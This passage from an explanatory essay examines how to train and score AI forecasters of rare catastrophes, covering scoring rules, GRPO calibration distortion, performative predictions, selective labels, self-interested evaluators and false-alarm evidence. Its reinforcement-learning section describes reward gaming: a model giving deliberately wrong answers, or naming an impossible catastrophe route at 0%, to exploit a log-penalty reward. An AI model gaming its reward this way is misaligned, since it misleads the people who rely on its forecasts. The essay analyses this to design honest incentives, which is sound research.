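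An honest report at least ties for the best reward under the clipping that Turtel and colleagues used. Ye and colleagues avoided the problem in their main experiments by using the Brier score, which needs no floor. Developers who want the log score can clip forecasts at both ends and set the floor far below any user's threshold. Lowering the floor from one in 1,000 to one in a million only doubles the largest possible penalty, from 6.9 to 13.8.

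### The experiment still to be done

A more useful experiment would train on events with probabilities from about 0.01% to 5%. Simulated accidents would be a good source because their true probabilities are known, so researchers could compare forecasts with those probabilities instead of with outcomes. With outcomes alone, they would need about 52,000 questions to distinguish a forecast of 0.05% from one of 0.1% when the true rate is 0.1%.

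The experiment should compare at least four methods:

- the Brier score
- the log score with a floor of one in a million
- a bounded log score covering cost ratios from 100 to 10,000
- the log score with oversampled dangers and corrected probabilities

Each training method needs its own tuning, several random seeds and the same computing power as the others. Researchers should choose the main measure in advance, such as users' costs at R = 100, 1,000 and 10,000.

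Oversampling real dangers may matter more here than the choice of score, because a single real danger affects the log score far more than a case without one does. At a true rate of 0.1%, only about one training question in 1,000 would involve a real danger. Adding more of them and correcting the probabilities afterward might let the model learn much faster. Even a clear result would not show whether skill at forecasting simulated accidents carries over to catastrophes caused by AI.

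### How reinforcement learning can spoil a proper reward

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so it encourages guessing. It also trains the model for accuracy, which counts misses and false alarms as equally harmful.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require facts from several passages, and removed some of the passages so that it would sometimes have to guess. When the reward depended only on whether the answer was right, the gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy averaged 37 percentage points. When they subtracted a Brier penalty for its confidence from the reward, the gap fell to 3 points and accuracy barely changed (62.1% instead of 63.0%). But on six other sets of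 questions, the gap with the penalty was still 21 points. A forecaster that is well calibrated on its training topics may therefore be badly calibrated on catastrophes, which it has never trained on.

Adding a log penalty instead would create a new problem, because the model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. Suppose its best answer has a chance a of being right and it states that confidence honestly. Its expected reward is

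With a Brier penalty: a − a(1 − a) = a²

With a log penalty: a + a log a + (1 − a) log(1 − a)

A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero under both the Brier and log versions of the reward. Under the Brier version, the expected reward for the likeliest answer is never below zero, so that answer is always best. Under the log version, the expected reward is negative when that answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, so on hard questions the model earns more by being wrong on purpose. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded proper scores avoid this if the reward for a right answer is large enough. Turtel and colleagues could use the log score safely because their model forecast events that someone else had chosen. A model asked to name the likeliest route to a catastrophe and estimate its probability could exploit the log version by naming an impossible route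 and giving it a probability of 0%.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, can distort even a bounded proper score. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With right-or-wrong rewards, the division mostly changes how much each question counts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes the result as maximizing 2 arcsin √a, where a is the chance of a right answer. This gives extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

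With probability forecasts, the division changes which report training favors. Let σ₁ be the spread of rewards within a group if the event happens and σ₀ the spread if it does not. Ye and colleagues show that in large groups, training pushes reports toward a distorted target. For a yes-or-no event it is

target odds = true odds × σ₀/σ₁

If the reports are close together around some probability p, then σ₀/σ₁ is roughly p/(1 − p) for any smooth proper score, because the slopes of the two penalties are proportional to p and 1 − p. The target odds are therefore roughly the true odds multiplied by the reported odds. If a danger has a 1% probability and the model correctly reports 1%, training pushes the report toward 0.01%. Lower reports lower the target further, so the reports keep falling for any event with a probability below 50%.

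In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained a simple model to report probabilities from 1% to 99% for 20 categories of events with known rates. When trained with GRPO, the model reported 1% for every category with a true rate below 50% and 99% for every category above it. When they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, the average calibration error fell from 24 percentage points to 0.2. They found the same problem in a language model that predicted the results of gene experiments, and the same change reduced its error from 29 points to 4.

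Accuracy would not have revealed the problem. It was 75% in the simple test with or without the division, because reports of 1% and 40% both count as "no" at a 50% cutoff. But a user with R = 50 should act when the risk is above about 2%, and would ignore a 40% danger that the model reported as 1%. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in forecasts of real events, where the division worsened the Brier and log scores but left accuracy about the same.

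The remedy is to subtract the group's average and skip the division, as Ye and colleagues and Turtel and colleagues both did. Turtel and colleagues also dropped a penalty that developers often add to keep a model close to its original version, because with it, the model would have been rewarded for repeating its old forecasts as well as for being accurate.

### Getting more training from each event

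Ye and colleagues also trained a model to search for its own evidence and to forecast the same event on several dates, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasts. On a test of later events, the model's Brier score (on the 0-to-2 scale) fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Training on one date per event lowered it only to 0.668. Using several dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome, when a warning is most useful.

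Most of the gain came from turning evidence into better probabilities. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the original by about 0.06. Other models' forecasts improved by only 0.01 to 0.02 when they were given articles the trained model had found. The trained model still trailed the crowd's forecasts by 0.40 on the log score, compared with 0.73 for the original model.

For rare dangers, forecasting each event on several dates helps less than one might expect from the number of forecasts. Ten forecasts made before one accident share the same outcome, so they teach the model how the evidence changed but give it only one example of an accident. If a set of 1,028 events contains one real catastrophe, forecasting each event on four dates still gives the model only one catastrophe to learn from.

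## Dealing with warnings that change the outcome or hide it

Every score compares a forecast with what happened. This comparison fails when the forecast changes the outcome, or when acting on the forecast prevents anyone from finding out whether it was right.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose a company adds a filter to a model whenever a forecaster puts the chance of a serious attack above 5%. The true chance is 20% without the filter and 2% with it.

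| Report | Company's response | Chance of an attack | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Adds the filter | 2% | 0.052 |
| 5.1% | Adds the filter | 2% | 0.021 |
| 2% | Does nothing | 20% | 0.192 |

No forecast can be right, because any report above 5% lowers the chance of an attack to 2%, and any other report leaves it at 20%. The forecaster scores best by reporting just over 5%, which matches neither risk. An honest forecaster who kept warning of 20% would look alarmist, because attacks would happen only a tenth as often as forecast.

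*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads governments to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases. The paper proposes a *conditional forecast*, which gives the risk under each possible response. For the company's filter, that would be 20% without it and 2% with it, and both numbers can be correct. This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the listed responses. If publishing the forecast also gave attackers ideas, the company's choice about the filter would not account for the forecast's whole effect.

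The larger difficulty is that nobody can check the forecast for the action not taken, so even a proper score can reward a false alarm. Suppose the true risk of an attack is 3% without a filter and 1% with it, and the company adds the filter only if it is forecast to cut the risk by more than five percentage points. An honest forecaster expects no filter and a Brier penalty of 0.029. A forecaster who reports 10% and 1% gets the filter installed, so the false 10% is never tested, and expects a penalty of only 0.010 because attacks are now rarer and easier to predict.

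One solution is to choose the action partly at random and divide each penalty by the probability of the action taken. The forecasts for each action then count equally on average, so lying about any of them raises the expected penalty. A company could do this with minor precautions, but it should not randomly omit a safeguard against weapons. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead proposes scoring two competing forecasters by how much each beats the other, so that neither gains by steering the company toward an action whose outcome is easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues also show that a forecaster's reward can combine a measure of how well the decision turns out, much as McCarthy suggested, with a proper score too small to make a worse decision attractive.

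### When publicity shifts the risk gradually

A forecast can also influence an outcome without triggering any particular decision. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. They prove that under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never honest in this sense.

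The table applies their model to a danger for which the honest report is 6%.

| Effect of reporting one percentage point more | Best report under the Brier score | Actual risk after that report |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the risk by 0.1 points | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Lowers the risk by 0.1 points | 9.7% | 5.6% |

When a published forecast changes the outcome, the forecaster scores better by making the event rarer and therefore easier to predict. The score then rewards false reassurance if publicity makes the danger worse, as it can with a bank run, and exaggeration if publicity makes people more careful.

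For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues found scores that keep this error as small as desired, but the rewards for accuracy become very uneven. An expert might earn millions of dollars for being accurate near one probability and a few cents near another. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

A more practical option for developers of AI forecasters is to train in rounds and treat each round's outcomes as fixed, so that the model never gets a reward for influencing them. In the first row of the table, if the model started by reporting 0%, the danger would occur 5.4% of the time. After retraining, the model would report 5.4% and the danger would occur 5.94% of the time. Further rounds would bring both figures to 6%.

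### Blocked requests and missing outcomes

When a filter blocks a request, nobody learns what the user would have done with the answer. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that it also arises with bail, because a court that detains a defendant cannot observe whether that person would have committed another crime.

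Training only on the cases let through can make a filter worse. If the only requests about toxins that get through come from students, a retrained filter may learn that all such requests are harmless. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that such retraining can produce a model as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows, even if users never change their behavior. They propose setting a plausible range for the probability of each unseen outcome and training against the worst case within it. A narrower range keeps the result closer to what full information would give.

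A company can narrow that range by having experts read a random sample of requests and count each harmful one as representing the similar requests they did not read. Suppose a filter screens a million requests and blocks 10,080.

| Group | Requests | Read by experts | Harmful ones found | Each stands for | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked, high score | 1,000 | 500 | 30 | 2 | 60 |
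| Blocked, lower score | 9,080 | 908 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Passed, near the threshold | 10,000 | 2,000 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Passed, low score | 979,920 | 980 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

The weights lower the estimated share of blocked requests that are harmful from 2.3% to 0.8%. Only about one request in 450 in the lower-scoring group is harmful, so blocking that group is worthwhile only if R is above about 450. The company learns this without answering any dangerous requests. If experts need to see the model's response, they can run the request in a closed system.

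The filter's misses are much harder to estimate. From the table, it appears to catch 80 of 95 harmful requests, or 84%. But if experts had found one harmful request in the last group, it would have counted as 1,000, and the estimated catch rate would have fallen to 7%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) describes the same instability in medicine. In its example, doctors screen 500 patients for cancer and biopsy mostly those with abnormal scans. The scan seems to catch 91% of cancers, but weighting lowers the estimate to 57%. This lower estimate depends on just five missed cancers, found among 40 biopsied patients with normal scans. If the biopsies had found only one, the estimate would have been 87%.

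Sampling more heavily where harm is likely makes better use of reviewers' time. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this every day. Posts that are widely seen or look risky are more likely to be selected, but every post has some chance, and the weights correct for the unequal chances of selection.

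Reviewers' mistakes matter most when harm is rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content is harmful and reviewers wrongly label 0.1% of harmless content as harmful, about half of the violations they find are not real. At that error rate, a reviewer reading the 980 low-scoring requests above would probably label at least one harmless request as harmful, which would add at least 1,000 nonexistent misses to the estimate. A second expert should therefore check every request in that group that the reviewer labels harmful.

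Expert judgment is still a substitute for an outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of predicting neurological recovery, evaluates patients with known outcomes separately from those for whom doctors had to guess what would have happened. Companies should also separate results based on known outcomes from those based on expert judgment, since an expert can recognize a dangerous question more reliably than they can judge a user's intentions.

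### Experts with a stake in the decision

A proper score rewards honesty only if the forecaster cares about nothing but the score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2012) studies experts who also care what the decision-maker does, such as a division head asked to forecast demand for a product the division wants to develop.

Suppose an evaluator earns up to $100,000 under a Brier score, plus a $5,000 bonus if the company releases the model. The company will release it if the evaluator reports a risk of 1% or less. An evaluator who believes the risk is 3% loses only $40 on average by reporting 1%, and gains the $5,000 bonus. Even an evaluator who believes the risk is 23% would earn more on average by reporting 1%.

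Boutilier proposes cancelling the expert's interest in the decision, here by also paying $5,000 if the company holds the model back. The company has to know the size of the stake, which may include shares, promotion or loyalty to colleagues. If it underestimated the stake by $500, an evaluator who believed the risk was 8% would still gain by reporting 1%. A score with more weight on thresholds just above 1% would penalize this lie more. Choosing evaluators who gain nothing from a release is simpler, though Boutilier points out that organizations often depend on insiders' knowledge.

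### Pressure to warn and pressure to stay quiet

If a company punishes an evaluator only for missed dangers, the evaluator can avoid punishment by always saying that danger cannot be ruled out. As with the forecaster's dilemma, the remedy is to have the evaluator state a probability for every case and to score all of them.

Outside such arrangements, people are often under pressure not to warn. Someone who warns about an improbable disaster will most likely see nothing happen and look foolish. Researchers asked 500 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences to imagine warning society about two AI risks that were equally important to prepare for. Respondents worried more about criticism for warning of an unlikely but severe risk than of a likely but moderate one (average ratings of 3.56 and 2.96). The scenario was hypothetical and the gap is modest, but the result suggests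 that the public record may understate experts' concern about the risks with the highest cost ratios.

The same team found that people were more willing to warn anonymously, and that they blamed a mistaken warner less if the warner had said the danger was unlikely. Stating a probability therefore informs the reader and can also reduce the blame a forecaster gets for a false alarm.

### Whether people stop listening

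The usual argument against frequent warnings is that people learn to ignore them. In Carnation, a town below a dam in Washington State, the evacuation siren went off by mistake eight times in four years. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found nobody else was coming.

Tornado warnings provide broader evidence, since about three-quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms. The findings conflict:

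- Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people than otherwise expected.
- Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, although they did not perceive the alarms as less accurate. They urge caution about the result.
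- Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether they took protective action.

People who fail to take shelter aren't always complacent. *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk* (Demuth, Vickery and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 23 survivors of two tornadoes in Georgia. The survivors had followed the threat closely, but many had nowhere safe to go.

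False alarms probably weaken people's response to later warnings in some settings, and the cost ratio R should include this effect. Suppose R is 1,000 and each false alarm lowers the chance that people heed the next real warning by a tenth of a percentage point. That adds 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 to the cost of a false alarm, doubling it from 1 to 2. R then falls to 500, and the action threshold rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. When R is high, a loss of trust can therefore matter even if it is too small for most surveys to detect.

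Fewer warnings are not necessarily better. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that US forecasters cut the share of false alarms from 73% to 70% between 2011 and 2015, while the share of tornadoes they detected fell from 75% to 58%. For every 100 tornadoes, that means about 67 fewer false alarms and 17 more misses. If people responded to warnings as before, the change was worthwhile only if a miss was less than four times as harmful as a false alarm. Protecting as many people as before would have required the share who heeded each warning to rise by 29%. Some of the missed tornadoes were very weak, which makes the change look better.

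Misses also damage trust, but in reassurances rather than warnings. Nautilus describes an experiment in which people given forecasts with many false alarms spent less on protection. Those given forecasts that often missed dangers spent more, because they stopped believing that "safe" meant safe. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* suggests presenting volcano alerts as signs of raised risk instead of predictions that an eruption will happen. If an alert gives a 5% chance of eruption, the absence of an eruption does not show that the alert was wrong.

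### The reassurance at L'Aquila

Small earthquakes had shaken L'Aquila, Italy, for months when a government commission on major risks met there on March 31, 2009. A local technician had been alarming residents by predicting a large earthquake. Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, told a television interviewer that the tremors posed no danger because they were releasing energy, reasoning that seismologists do not accept. He also agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. The destructive earthquake struck six days after the meeting.

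The experts had good reason to doubt the technician's predictions. The mistake was to turn "a large earthquake is unlikely" into "there is no danger". Suppose the chance that week was one in 1,000. Evacuating the whole city would have been hard to justify, but spending a night outdoors was a much smaller burden for a family, so a family deciding whether to do it had a much higher R. Relatives of some victims testified that their families had usually gone outside after tremors but stayed in that night because they had been reassured.

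In the trial mentioned earlier, prosecutors accused De Bernardinis and six scientists of giving the public careless and misleading reassurance, not of failing to predict the earthquake. The courts eventually cleared the scientists. They upheld De Bernardinis's conviction but cut his sentence from six years to two.

Many scientists feared that the prosecution would lead experts to keep silent or to warn about everything. That risk is real if courts judge advice by whether a disaster followed. Courts can avoid it by asking whether the statement matched the evidence available when the expert made it. By that test, "there is no danger" would have been just as wrong if no earthquake had followed.
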